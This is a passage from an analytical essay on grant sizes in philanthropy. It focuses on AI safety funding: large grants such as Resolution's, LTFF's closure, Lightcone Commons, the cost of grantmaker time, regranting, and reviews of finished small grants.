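Andreoni, Payne and Smith (2013) made a fairer comparison, between British charities that won lottery funding and those that applied but were turned down. Overall, the grants did not displace other income, and their benefits could last for several years. The effect was stronger for small charities, and possibly for seed funding. This supports the claim that a grant needn't drive other donors away, but suggests the gains are greatest for organisations much smaller than Scott's typical recipient, which has 50 staff.

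Both studies compare a grant with no grant, so neither can show whether fifty gifts of $100,000 would have achieved more than one of $5 million. Scott's gifts, like the Howard Hughes awards to scientists, also gave recipients freedom as well as large sums, and an organisation might value $1 million with no conditions more than $2 million with many.

Information about results is also limited. Recipients most often tracked the gift's impact by counting the people they served (44%), while 32% collected no information and 2% ran a randomised trial. One organisation reported that it had gone from serving 6,000 people a year to 16,000. To compare that increase with other uses of the money, a funder would need to know what it cost and what the extra 10,000 people would have done otherwise.

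### How large grants help an organisation

An organisation with one year's funding can safely promise a new employee only one year's work. A larger, longer grant lets the organisation offer a permanent job, which should attract people who already have secure jobs. The organisation can also plan projects that take several years. Nearly 60% of Scott's recipients intended to spend their gift over two to five years, and another 36% over six years or more. About half said the gift had enabled them to take risks they would not otherwise have considered.

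A large one-off gift differs from long-term support, however. One leader told Smith Arrillaga and colleagues that hiring people with Scott's money would have been unsustainable, so the organisation paid off debt and built an endowment instead. Sixty-two percent of foundation leaders worried that recipients would face a "funding cliff" when the money ran out. About a quarter of the recipients expected some or a lot of difficulty covering the continuing costs of what they had started, but only 7% expected a lot.

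Large gifts can also make an organisation more credible to other funders. In the survey, 61% of recipients had cited Scott's gift to other funders as evidence of their credibility, and about half believed it had brought them new funders. Half said fundraising had become easier, while 13% said it had become harder. Only 7% had heard from a funder that it was ending its support because of the gift. Consistent with this, 16% of foundation leaders said they would be less likely to fund an organisation that had received money from Scott. But other donors may have been responding to Scott's approval as much as to the size of the gift.

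### Time spent on applications and reports

A single large grant also saves paperwork. In the 2006 study, grantees spent an average of 63 hours on applications, reports and other requirements for a programme grant, and 40 hours for an operating grant. At the median grant sizes, that is roughly $950 per hour for programme grants and $1,250 for operating grants. If a $5,000 grant also took 63 hours, it would bring in $79 per hour, before counting the time that unsuccessful applicants spend.

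Many funders ask less of applicants for small grants, but applicants still seem to find the requirements excessive. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Applying for Grants Is Still a Burden, Say Fundraisers* reports on surveys of 460 grantmakers and 300 grant seekers. Among the grantmakers, 55% had revised their applications to ask less of people seeking small sums. But 72% of fundraisers said that applications for small grants were rarely, if ever, appropriate for the amount at stake.

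Charities in Britain spend at least £900 million a year on applications to foundations, Fiennes, Bull and Sandford estimate in *Understanding and Reducing the System Costs of Foundations' Application Processes* (2022). That is 5.6% of the money they raise, but the share is at least 17.5% for charities with an annual income below £100,000. These figures compare small charities with larger ones, so they don't directly measure the cost of small grants. Asking charities may not produce better figures. When Fiennes and colleagues asked how many applications charities made and how long each one took, the answers accounted for only about half of the staff time spent on applications.

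The software company Plinth gives a less reliable estimate in *46% of grants cost more than they're worth*. It puts the total cost of a British grant to the funder and all applicants at £6,600, nearly half of which falls on organisations that get nothing. The figure depends on rough assumptions, such as that for every successful applicant, 60 organisations read the instructions and start work but don't apply. A funder of small grants who invites a few people to apply would have much lower costs.

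Reporting adds about eight hours a year for a typical grant, according to the Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Why Do We Bother?*, which recommends that funders abolish reporting in its present form. A funder can reduce the time grantees spend on proposals and reports without making its grants larger. During the pandemic, many foundations cut questions from their forms, and the Center's *Before and After 2020* (2023) found that grantees of the foundations it had surveyed repeatedly were spending 25% less time on proposals.

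Open Philanthropy's *Grant investigation policy*, written before the funder was renamed Coefficient Giving, lets some teams compensate applicants who have spent a lot of time on a proposal that is then declined. They can pay up to $2,500 for the first two to ten hours and up to $250 for each further hour. At those maximum rates, 20 hours costs $5,000, as much as an entire small grant. But paperwork may matter less across a whole grant programme. *What is the overhead of grantmaking?* uses a simple model that includes the hours lost on unsuccessful applications, and concludes that overhead is less important than its author had expected.

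### AI safety costs that can't be divided

Four kinds of cost in AI safety are particularly hard to divide.

| Cost | Why small sums may not be enough | What $5,000 could still pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | An experiment on a large model may give no result until it is complete | A test on a small or existing model |
| Salaried research team | People need a reliable income before they leave other jobs, and a team needs managers and support staff | A short project by one person |
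| Legal or policy organisation | A court case or a bill can take years, and deadlines don't wait for the next grant | A briefing paper or some initial legal advice |
| Secure facilities | One weak point can expose everything, so partial protection may not satisfy a company that shares its models | An outside review of security plans |

Computing is the easiest of these to divide, since companies sell it by the hour, and salaries are harder. A notice on the *Opportunities Board*, a jobs site, offers $198,000 a year for an operations post at Resolution, the alignment organisation that received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant. A $5,000 grant would cover about nine days of that salary. Researchers can cost more, and Alignment Research Center's *Researcher (expression of interest)* gives a range of $150,000–400,000 for most people. Coefficient encourages its strongest grantees to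 budget for higher salaries and more computing so that they can compete for staff and do important technical research.

Resolution's $160 million grant shows how quickly these costs add up. The organisation began in June 2026 and announced the grant in July, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is a base amount and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the organisation needs. The grant therefore has some of the advantages of staged funding, although the first stage is already very large.

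The money is for researchers, the use of AI models in mathematical and other research, and computer chips to run small and medium-sized experiments. Resolution doesn't plan any large training runs. It will pay well above the usual rates at nonprofits and universities, though it can't match the shares that leading AI companies offer. According to the jobs notice, it is growing to more than 60 staff in six months. At $198,000 each, 60 people would cost about $12 million a year in salaries alone.

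In its launch announcement, Resolution argues that one large organisation can do things that several small ones can't. AI companies may not share their most advanced models with outside researchers who lack strong security, and a large organisation can spread its cost over many projects. Researchers who work together can also combine their ideas more often. If separate groups exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives within a few years, they will have only a handful of chances to build on each other's work.

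A large grant can also spare an organisation a long search for money. Manifund, a funding platform whose regrantors supported one of Resolution's predecessors, describes a problem it calls "funder chicken", in which each donor waits for the others to pay. Resolution had a confirmed grant six weeks after its first conversation with Coefficient. It depends on Coefficient alone for now, but an organisation can also raise a large budget from several sources. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes commitments to an AI safety research nonprofit from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others.

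Resolution's arguments are plausible, but they come from the organisation that needed the money, and it is too new to judge by its results. Its impact will also be smaller than its staff numbers suggest, because the founding team was already working on alignment. They came from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a research group that started with much smaller grants. The grant's counterfactual impact therefore depends on how much more they achieve together and on what the new recruits would have done elsewhere.

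Resolution acknowledges that experienced researchers are scarce and that it may take some from other organisations. It doesn't currently plan to hire beginners who need a lot of mentoring, and it worries that they may have fewer opportunities as a result. It will regrant a small part of the $108 million to fund outside alignment research and infrastructure that other groups share.

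## How large AI safety grants are, and what each one costs to make

Over a few months, BlueDot Impact's rapid-grants programme made 77 grants worth just over $50,000 in total, or about $650 each, mostly to people taking or teaching BlueDot's courses. Resolution's $160 million would pay for about 246,000 grants of that size. Most of BlueDot's grants paid for computing to test a model, train a small one or repeat a published safety experiment. BlueDot has since raised its grant limit to $10,000.

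The Long-Term Future Fund's grants are larger on average than Manifund's. The fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million between 2017 and 2026, according to EA Funds, the organisation it belonged to. That is an average of roughly $42,000. Manifund gives experts their own budgets to grant from (regranting), and its *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants worth $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000.

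Grants in the hundreds of thousands mostly go to organisations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists 88 grants funded by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, divided more than $5 million among 11 grantees (*Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). The British government's AI Security Institute, which runs the Alignment Project with companies and other funders, announced the project's first recipients in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Coefficient Giving publicly listed 226 AI safety grants for 2025.

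| Funder | Grants | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, first rapid grants | 77 | Just over $50,000 | $650 |
| Manifund, all regranting | 331 | $5.1 million | $15,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2017–2026 | Over 820 | Just under $35 million | $42,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | 88 | $34.3 million | $390,000 |
| Frontier Model Forum, one group of grantees | 11 | Over $5 million | Over $450,000 |
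| UK AISI, first Alignment Project awards | 60 | Up to £27 million | At most £450,000 |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | 226 | About $400 million | $1.8 million |

The £27 million is all the money available to the Alignment Project, which plans further rounds, so its true average grant is probably smaller. Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund also support some work outside AI safety.

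Coefficient's average grant is about 2,700 times BlueDot's, so small grants account for very little of the field's money. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient funds, runs on a single $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). That is slightly more than the Long-Term Future Fund gave out in total over nine years.

### Averages and typical grants

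Manifund's 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026, has 146 grants worth about $2 million. The average grant is $13,600, but the median is about $6,500 because a few large grants raise the average. About half of the grants (72) were for $5,000 or less. Together they make up about 9% of the money, while the ten largest make up 43%. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's awards are larger, with a median of about $240,000, and less uneven. They range from $15,950 to just over $2 million, and only five are below $50,000.

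A grant's size can also be a poor guide to the size of the project it funds. Forethought, a research group that studies how to manage the arrival of superintelligence, received $365,000 through Manifund in February 2026, in five grants of $200,000, $100,000, $50,000, $10,000 and $5,000. The $5,000 grant would count as a microgrant if judged by size alone, but it was little more than 1% of the total.

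Projects receive more than one grant often enough to distort a comparison by grant size. Of the 72 grants of $5,000 or less, 24 went to projects that collected more than $5,000 from Manifund's regrantors during the same cycle. Over the programme's history, the average is about $15,000 per grant but $25,000 per project, because 331 grants went to 201 projects. A funder who wants to know whether small projects do more good per dollar should therefore add up each project's grants before comparing them.

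### The Long-Term Future Fund closes

The Long-Term Future Fund, the best-known source of grants in the tens of thousands of dollars, closed in 2026. Caleb Parikh, who led it, explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that he and the other managers had other work they thought would do more good, and that the fund was less needed than in 2017, when few others made grants in AI safety.

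A third reason was legal. Some of the grants that most excited Parikh went to individuals or companies instead of charities, or supported work close to political advocacy. These took a disproportionate amount of time and created legal and reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. Over time, he came to consider only grants the charity could easily handle. He thinks the charity's caution was reasonable and says most of the fund's grants caused no such difficulty.

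The legal difficulty depends on the kind of recipient, but small grants run into it more often because so many go to individuals. A large grant to an established charity needs a familiar contract, while $5,000 for a student abroad may raise questions about tax, foreign payments and whether the work counts as charitable. Jay K, commenting on a post by Luke Muehlhauser (2026), *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, says that legal risk and operating costs rise roughly in line with the number of grants, whatever their size. Grants to individuals, grants abroad and grants with restrictions add hidden costs. All of this raises the fixed cost in the earlier formula for the best grant size, which favours giving such recipients somewhat more at a time.

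EA Funds has replaced the fund with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new full-time team. The new fund's grants will typically be below $150,000 and rarely above $300,000, and EA Funds doesn't expect to make any above about $1 million for the foreseeable future. The new fund can still support individuals and other recipients who are legally awkward to fund, and EA Funds is trying to make these grants easier to process.

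EA Funds argues that AI safety is about to receive more money than the field's organisations can use. Large grants need recipients, and most new organisations start with small grants. Whether a pilot happens often depends on a first grant of $25,000, but many large funders don't make grants that small. A founder may also have to choose between months of uncertain fundraising and a safe job, so reliable early funding could lead more people to start organisations. EA Funds was raising money when it made this case, and gave no figures for how many more people become founders because of small grants.

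### How Lightcone Commons divides the work and the bill

About $0.9 million of the old fund's remaining money went to its successor. The former managers kept control of the other roughly $2.8 million and planned to give most of it through Lightcone Commons, a platform that one of them, Oliver Habryka, launched in 2026.

*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes a platform where evaluators read applications for all the funders and rank the projects by priority, whereas on most platforms each funder reads applications separately. Each funder then chooses which evaluators to follow and how far down their lists to go, or picks projects directly. If two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in the round. For example, if one would give the project up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the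 second funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

The method comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It splits costs among donors, which weakens each donor's incentive to wait for the others to pay. Applicants also didn't have to write separate proposals, because the platform imported live applications from the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund.

Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million. Tallinn offered $10 million on condition that others gave the same amount, and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient, planned to give about $5 million. About $4 million was due to come from the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which would have spent it on similar projects anyway, so not all of the other donors' money counts as leverage from Tallinn's offer. The first round's grants are now decided, according to the Lightcone Commons website.

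The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also tried to bring in other donors' money. About $9.7 million of its 2025 total was in matching pledges, which a project can collect only if it raises money elsewhere. Applicants who accepted such a pledge got a boost in the evaluation. Lightcone Commons has dropped that boost, and its evaluators will instead judge whether a pledge makes a grant more cost-effective.

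### What an hour of a grantmaker's time costs

A new grantmaker at Coefficient moves about $15,000 in grants per hour of work, by the earlier calculation from Muehlhauser's figures. Spending five hours on a $5,000 grant could displace $75,000 of other giving, 15 times the value of the grant. If the grantmaker moved $100 million in the first year, which Muehlhauser considers plausible, the same five hours could displace $250,000.

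For most small grants the real cost is far below $75,000, because the other money is only delayed. If a year's delay reduces its value by a tenth, as assumed earlier, the five hours cost $7,500, which is still more than the grant. A tenth may be too low for someone who expects AI to change the world very soon. Muehlhauser reports that many employees of leading AI companies expect AI to fully automate AI research within a year or two. Anyone who agrees might think money given after that will achieve very little.

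The $15,000 is also an average. It includes renewals for organisations Coefficient already knows well, and some of these renewals take little time for their size. A grantmaker with five fewer hours in the year would presumably drop the least useful work and still make the largest and clearest grants.

Some funders distribute a fixed sum, so the hours their evaluators work don't affect how much they give. Twelve evaluators took part in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, which allocated $34.3 million. If each had worked the 30 hours that the fund officially asks for, they would have worked 360 hours in total and allocated about $95,000 an hour. But if one of them had worked an hour less, the fund would still have given away the full $34.3 million, though it would have chosen grants a little less carefully.

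People with much less money to give can also make small grants. The Transformative AI Fund started with about $1 million and planned to have two people working mainly on grants. If they take a year to give it away, each hour of their time moves about $250, so spending five hours on a $5,000 grant displaces at most $1,250 in other grants. The fund may well have enough time to read every promising application, and then those five hours displace nothing. Even if the fund raised ten times as much with the same staff, each hour would move $2,500, a sixth of Coefficient's figure.

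Coefficient can use this difference by funding an intermediary. Making 1,000 grants of $5,000 at five hours each would take one grantmaker two and a half years. A single $5 million grant to a regranting programme might take Coefficient 50 hours. Someone would still have to evaluate the small grants, but the programme can use people whose work on them doesn't delay tens of millions of dollars in other grants.

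### Whether evaluators' hours are the main limit

Only about 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time, according to a rough estimate by Julian Hazell (2026) in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*. While working at Coefficient, he regularly saw proposals that seemed good enough to fund get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to investigate them. Several other major funders have told 80,000 Hours that staff capacity also limits their giving. Hazell and Muehlhauser were both trying to recruit grantmakers, so they had some reason to emphasise the shortage, but they were also best placed to see the backlog of proposals.

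Parikh thinks that giving away billions of dollars well depends less on adding evaluators' hours than on finding people who notice important but overlooked ideas and act on them quickly. Full-time grantmakers spend little time doing research or building organisations, so they can struggle to develop the confidence to back an unpopular idea. The Long-Term Future Fund relied largely on people who mostly did such work and made grants on the side. If Parikh is right, hiring more full-time evaluators would speed up decisions but might not improve them.

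The blogger Scott Alexander raised a different objection in the comments on Muehlhauser's post. He said he could name five organisations that he thought would each make good use of another $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary evaluators, sometimes including him, who investigate for a month or two and then give millions to organisations like these. If that works, he argued, Coefficient could do the same without many more staff.

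Muehlhauser answered that an organisation may have a funding gap for several reasons. It may want money from somebody other than Coefficient, or its uses for more money may fall short of Coefficient's standard. It may have become able to spend more only since its last grant, or it may be waiting for Coefficient to find time to consider a larger one. More staff would help only in the last two cases.

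Marcus Abramovitch, a Manifund regrantor, questioned whether grantmakers are in short supply. He estimated that about 1,400 people work full-time on AI safety and that there are about 50 full-time grantmakers, or 28 people per grantmaker. Since an organisation might have ten staff, and many grants are renewals, he thought one grantmaker should easily manage more than 28. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 is probably too low, and that the relevant number is how many people could work in the field if they were funded. Nobody knows that number, so the ratio is weak evidence about whether there is a shortage.

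Muehlhauser's argument depends heavily on a kind of grantmaking that Coefficient increasingly does, in which it decides which organisation the field is missing, looks for someone to found it and helps that person get started. This takes far more staff time per dollar than reading applications, and Muehlhauser expects the new recruits to spend most of their time on it and the strategy work behind it. Aaron Scher, another commenter, pointed out that the value of hiring more grantmakers therefore depends on how well this approach works, and said he hadn't seen enough evidence to be confident that it works well.

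Parikh's successors at EA Funds agree with Muehlhauser that the field has too few organisations. They hope to find founders by taking applications from anyone and making small grants quickly. Coefficient searches for founders itself, and has closed one of its open calls for proposals to free up staff to do so. Small grants will relieve the shortage if good founders come forward once they can get $25,000 quickly. But if founders mostly need persuading, introductions and months of advice, grantmakers will do more good by spending their time on a few large projects.

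The claim that Coefficient is short of staff time seems well supported. The Transformative AI Fund, however, is short of money, since it says it could give away several times its initial budget. It makes sense for Coefficient's grantmakers to leave $5,000 grants to other funders.

Funders can also spend less time on each decision. Buhl, another commenter, asked why Coefficient doesn't investigate less thoroughly instead of hiring more people. Hazell replied that AI safety funders already seem to accept less rigorous investigations than they did a year earlier. Less rigor is easiest to justify for small grants, because a mistake loses little money. If an hour of evaluation costs $1,500 (a tenth of $15,000), a funder can spend ten minutes evaluating a $5,000 grant before the cost exceeds 5% of the grant.

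### Regranting

A regrantor often already knows the applicant's field, and sometimes the applicant, so a decision that would take a foundation days may take an hour. The regrantors on Manifund are mostly people with other jobs in AI safety, such as Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Each can approve a grant without a committee, which is faster but carries the risk described earlier, that the most optimistic person in a group will fund a harmful project.

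People given their own budgets don't necessarily make small grants. Of the 14 regrantors in Manifund's 2025 cycle, two, Ryan Kidd and Austin Chen, made 53 of the 72 grants of $5,000 or less. Marius Hobbhahn had intended to support individuals studying scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, but he gave about half of his remaining budget, $25,000, to Lightcone Infrastructure, the established nonprofit behind Lightcone Commons. A busy expert may find it easier to support a familiar organisation than to look for five unknown people who need $5,000 each.

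Many of the smallest grants were also contributions to larger projects. Chen, who founded Manifund, gave $3,000 as an initial offer to a film project that eventually raised $100,000, nearly all of it from another regrantor. Such a contribution takes little investigation, but it differs from finding and funding a $3,000 project. Manifund also has to process each payment, so regranting saves much more time on judgement than on administration.

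### Short forms and quick decisions

BlueDot aims to decide within about five working days. For grants above $5,000, it may add a short call. It can move quickly partly because it has already seen many applicants at work on its courses. A fund without that knowledge would have to spend more time or accept more mistakes.

Large grants can also start with a short application. Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures expected to award around $10 million to projects on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer, with most grants between $100,000 and $2 million. The first application should take under an hour for someone who already has an idea, according to Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*.

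UK AISI's Alignment Project asked for full proposals only from applicants with a good chance of getting a grant. More than 800 applied, 101 reached the second stage and 60 received grants. About 700 applicants therefore didn't have to write a full proposal, and the expert reviewers had only 101 to read. A two-stage process makes less sense for a $5,000 grant, where the first form should contain everything the funder needs.

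Shorter forms can create more work for evaluators if they attract more applications. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and has evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund four times, says in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the fund had over 200 applications in 2026 even after an initial filter. He says the process was clearly breaking down. The official time for an evaluator is 30 hours, or nine minutes for each of 200 applications, but Mowshowitz has sometimes spent several times as many hours.

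### Shared evaluation

Lightcone Commons tries to solve this problem by letting evaluators ignore applications outside their expertise. Staff also read and rate each application first. Evaluators can expect to spend at least 40 to 50 hours getting started, then 20 to 30 hours on each quarterly round.

Sharing this work saves little time at first. Habryka suggests that a funder allow about 50 hours to choose projects directly, or about ten to rely on unfamiliar evaluators. The eight funders he listed for the first round would therefore spend 400 hours choosing directly or 80 hours relying on evaluators, but the seven evaluators he named would need at least another 280 to 350 hours. Sharing saves more time later, when evaluators need fewer hours and each new funder adds only ten. The first funders may still get better decisions for the same effort, because the evaluators know more.

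The platform charges funders 5% on top of each grant, with 2% going to the evaluators and 3% covering logistics. On a $5,000 grant, that gives the evaluators $100 and the platform $150, which may not cover even an hour or two of checking and paperwork. On a $500,000 grant, the fee is $25,000. Large grants will therefore probably subsidise small ones, so the fee on a small grant is probably less than the cost of making it.

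Between rounds, chosen individuals can make grants immediately from their own budgets on the platform. If the next round awards money to the same project, the first part of the award repays the early grant, so the person who made it can use the money again a few months later. The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes similar early payments, called speculation grants. By the end of its 2025 round, it had paid about $6.7 million in this way to organisations on its final list, and only $0.59 million of that exceeded what the evaluators later recommended. This suggests that quick decisions can agree fairly well with slower ones, but the figures leave out any organisation that received an early payment and then no recommendation.

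### Minimum sizes

A funder can also refuse to make very small grants. One Long-Term Future Fund manager recalled, without being sure of the exact figure, that the organisation handling the fund's operations preferred not to make grants below about $2,000. Administering a smaller grant might cost more than the grant was worth.

A minimum grant size of this kind avoids many decisions but saves very little money. In Manifund's 2025 cycle, 25 of the 146 grants were for about $1,000 or less, and together they came to roughly $16,000, less than 1% of the total. Dropping them would have eliminated one in six grant decisions, but also a $900 grant for a student to present his research at NeurIPS, a major AI conference. Most of BlueDot's grants would probably fall below the same minimum.

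Whether such grants are worth making depends on what the person approving them already knows. A foundation on another continent would need an hour or more to check that the student was genuine and the trip useful, whereas his supervisor would already know. A funder could give a conference or a university department $20,000 for travel and let it divide the money, which would replace twenty or more separate contracts with one.

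## Reviews of finished small grants

Funders who write about their grants usually pick the ones that went well. To find out how often small grants fail, someone has to look for the results of every grant in a set. Few people have done this for AI safety, and the most useful attempt covers only 23 grants.

### Long-Term Future Fund grants from 2018 and 2019

The Long-Term Future Fund made these 23 grants, worth $803,650, in November 2018 and April 2019. Nuño Sempere reviewed them in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021). He searched Google and two online forums for traces of each project and judged how well it had gone. He worked quickly, contacted few grantees, and left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

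| Outcome | Grants | Total | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | $29,750 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | $29,450 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | $26,700 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | $36,700 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | $48,000 |

Eleven grants did as well as expected or better. They made up 48% of all the grants, 41% of the money, and 65% of the grants whose results Sempere could find. He put the success rate at 30–40%. He was partly disappointed by that rate, but thought it might be about right for a funder practising hits-based giving.

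The 11 successful grants averaged $29,600 and the six disappointing ones $31,700, which is hardly a difference. The grants that beat expectations were smaller on average than the outright failures, but there were only three such failures, and if one had been $20,000 smaller, the two averages would have been almost the same. The three grants that fell short of hopes were the smallest of all.

Whether larger or smaller grants look more successful depends on how the six grants with very little information turned out. If all six failed, the successful grants would average $29,600 and the unsuccessful ones $39,800. If all six succeeded, the successful grants would average $36,100 and the unsuccessful ones $31,700.

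In a set this small, even a wide gap between small and large grants could be due to luck. Suppose that, of the 17 grants with known results, seven of the eight smallest had succeeded but only four of the nine largest. Chance would produce a gap at least that wide about 13% of the time. If half of small grants succeed and 35% of large ones do, a reviewer would need about 170 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Since the average grant was $35,000, we can also learn little from the set about grants of $5,000 or $500,000.

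The labels also don't measure impact per dollar. A cheap workshop that goes to plan and a research project that changes the field both count as successes. One or two of the 11 successes may account for most of the good that all 23 grants did. Robert Miles, for example, received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His videos averaged about 107,000 views in the two years after the grant, up from 20,000, and Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. But he said the value of the videos probably depends on whether they produce researchers, donors or some wider change, which is much harder to measure than views.

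Grantees with little trace online have not necessarily failed. Sempere was at first inclined to assume that they had achieved nothing, but when he followed up on some of them, he found that several had done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

Grantees with experience in the kind of work they proposed seem to have done significantly better. This could easily distort a comparison by grant size, because people with a good record can ask for more money. Sempere suggests a model in which people try something unpaid, show that they can do it, and get a grant later, though he says this has drawbacks. One is presumably that only people with savings can afford the unpaid stage. A grant of a few thousand dollars could open that stage to others, but a funder making such grants should expect more failures than the Long-Term Future Fund had, because it would be paying for people to find out whether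 they are good at the work.

### ACX Grants

Scott Alexander's ACX Grants programme has followed up more grants, but less systematically. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* has 73 entries from rounds in late 2021 and early 2024, on subjects from AI safety to fish welfare. The two rounds together cost about $3 million, or roughly $41,000 per entry. Alexander asked the grantees what had happened and published their answers with his own comments.

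He didn't sort the grants into successes and failures, so the programme has no success rate to compare with Sempere's. In 17 of the 73 entries (23%), he had received no new update. For two of those he could find no sign of the project, and another grantee now runs an AI safety group at the University of Buenos Aires. Two grantees returned the money. One of them had found that his neuroscience project needed more work than the programme could realistically fund, a clear example of a grant below the minimum viable size.

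Some results would be hard to classify in any case. One grant supported a Seattle campaign for approval voting, which lets voters choose as many candidates as they like. The city council put a rival reform on the ballot, apparently to stop the campaign, and that reform narrowly won. Alexander wasn't sure whether to call this a success, since Seattle got a new voting system but not the one the grant was for.

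The updates rarely include grant sizes, so they show no pattern by size. Manifold, a prediction-market site and one of the programme's best-known successes, received $20,000, about half the average grant, but one success doesn't show that smaller grants do better.

The 2025 round gives a better idea of the usual amounts. Alexander funded 42 of 654 applications, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025). Several grants were for $5,000, at least nine were for $50,000, and one was for $150,000. Three grants, for $65,000, $85,000 and $94,000, went to projects from earlier rounds. If a later review finds that the larger grants in this round did better, that may be because some recipients had already proved themselves.

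Alexander tried to estimate whether the $3 million was well spent. Companies that began with his grants were worth about $50 million on paper. A very early investor usually gets about 5% of a company, which would have given the programme a stake of $2.5 million. Only about a fifth of the grants went to would-be companies, so if the charitable grants did equally well, they would be "worth" another $10 million. Alexander treats the figure only as a sanity check. Much of the $50 million came from a single company, and market value is a poor measure of good done.

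Alexander was disappointed that grantees with good credentials usually did better than small, scrappy start-ups, with Manifold as the main exception. This agrees with Sempere's finding about experience, but it creates a problem for a small funder, because well-credentialed people can more easily find money elsewhere. Innovate Animal Ag, one of the best performers, had already received support from Open Philanthropy. Alexander says it seemed to need more funding anyway, and he isn't sure how much the possibility of other funding should count against such grants.

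Lobbying and advocacy groups impressed Alexander most. Good Ancestors, which grew out of a small exploratory grant to an Australian lobbyist, persuaded the Australian government to sign an international declaration on AI safety. Alexander thinks its work goes a substantial way towards justifying the money spent on the whole programme. But he cautions that lobbyists may just be better than scientists at sounding successful. Some grantmakers had also told him they feared that another lobbying group, which looked excellent, was doing harm by taking attention from better ones.

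He had often doubted that a clever project would get beyond a promising intermediate result, and he says he was right in almost every such case.

### Forecasting projects valued after the fact

In 2023 Alexander and Manifold tested a method that put a dollar value on every project in a set. Investors funded forecasting projects in exchange for shares in them. Six months later, five judges estimated what each project had turned out to be worth, and Alexander bought the shares at the median estimate. Manifund, which grew out of the trial, counts 20 projects and a prize pool of $30,000. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini Grants Results* counts 18 projects, which cost investors $33,220, or about $1,850 per project.

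The judges valued the results at $21,125, or $31,125 after Alexander and Manifold's Austin Chen raised their bids for two projects they liked. Each dollar bought 64 to 94 cents of value. At the median estimates, only one project was worth more than investors had paid for it, compared with three at the higher bids.

The best result came from one of the cheapest projects. An investor paid $300 to support classes on rationality and effective altruism (using evidence to do the most good) at the University of Maryland. The teacher expected about 10 students and got 60, and the judges valued the project at $7,500. At the median estimates, the project accounted for over a third of the total value and less than 1% of the money. Without it, each dollar would have bought only 41 cents of value.

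The judges hadn't really wanted the largest investment, $8,000 to subsidise betting on the prediction market Polymarket. Small projects therefore look better than large ones in this trial, but neither example is clear-cut. The teacher set the $300 price, which doesn't cover his time. Chen pointed out in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that $7,400 of the Polymarket project's money came from a relative of its founder, so the investment is weak evidence of how outside investors would have chosen.

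The values are also very uncertain. Alexander estimated how many of the Maryland students might go on to donate or do useful work, and got a value of about $100,000, over 13 times the judges' final figure. He noted that this kind of reasoning makes every education or movement-building grant look vastly better than any other kind. That may be correct, or it may mean that people overestimate how many students will stay committed. Funders of AI safety courses have the same difficulty.

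The valuation of another project, to fund investigative journalism in India, depended heavily on how the estimates were combined. Marcus Abramovitch valued it at $50,000 because he thought it might eventually be worth millions, but the median of the five estimates was $1,000. The mean would have been at least $10,000. The median is a strange choice for a funder that practises hits-based giving, because a single judge who sees a possible hit that the others miss barely affects it.

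One project outside the trial shows how reviews of finished work can overstate a funder's counterfactual impact. No one invested in the *Base Rate Times*, a news-style website for prediction markets, because its founder had set the price too high. He built it anyway with his own money, and the judges valued it at $6,000. If investors had paid for it, it would have counted as one of the trial's best results, even though it would have existed without them.

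Alexander gave the trial four out of ten, and Chen would have given it six.

### What small funders say went wrong

A grant can be too small to change what the recipient does. One participant in the forecasting trial, who received $540, wrote in the comments that he had delivered none of the code, models, data or paper he had promised. He had started well and then moved on to other things. He mostly blamed himself, but also said he had greatly overestimated how much of his time $540 could buy. For someone with a demanding job, a sum like that may create an obligation without freeing up a week to meet it.

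Leong, Morenikeji and Kristoffersson expected this problem in *AI Safety Microgrant Round* (2022), which offered grants of up to $2,000 from a total of $6,000, mostly to help bring people into the field. They said they would consider smaller requests, but that in many cases small grants "don't make much of a counterfactual difference". They wrote this before making any grants, so it is an informed guess.

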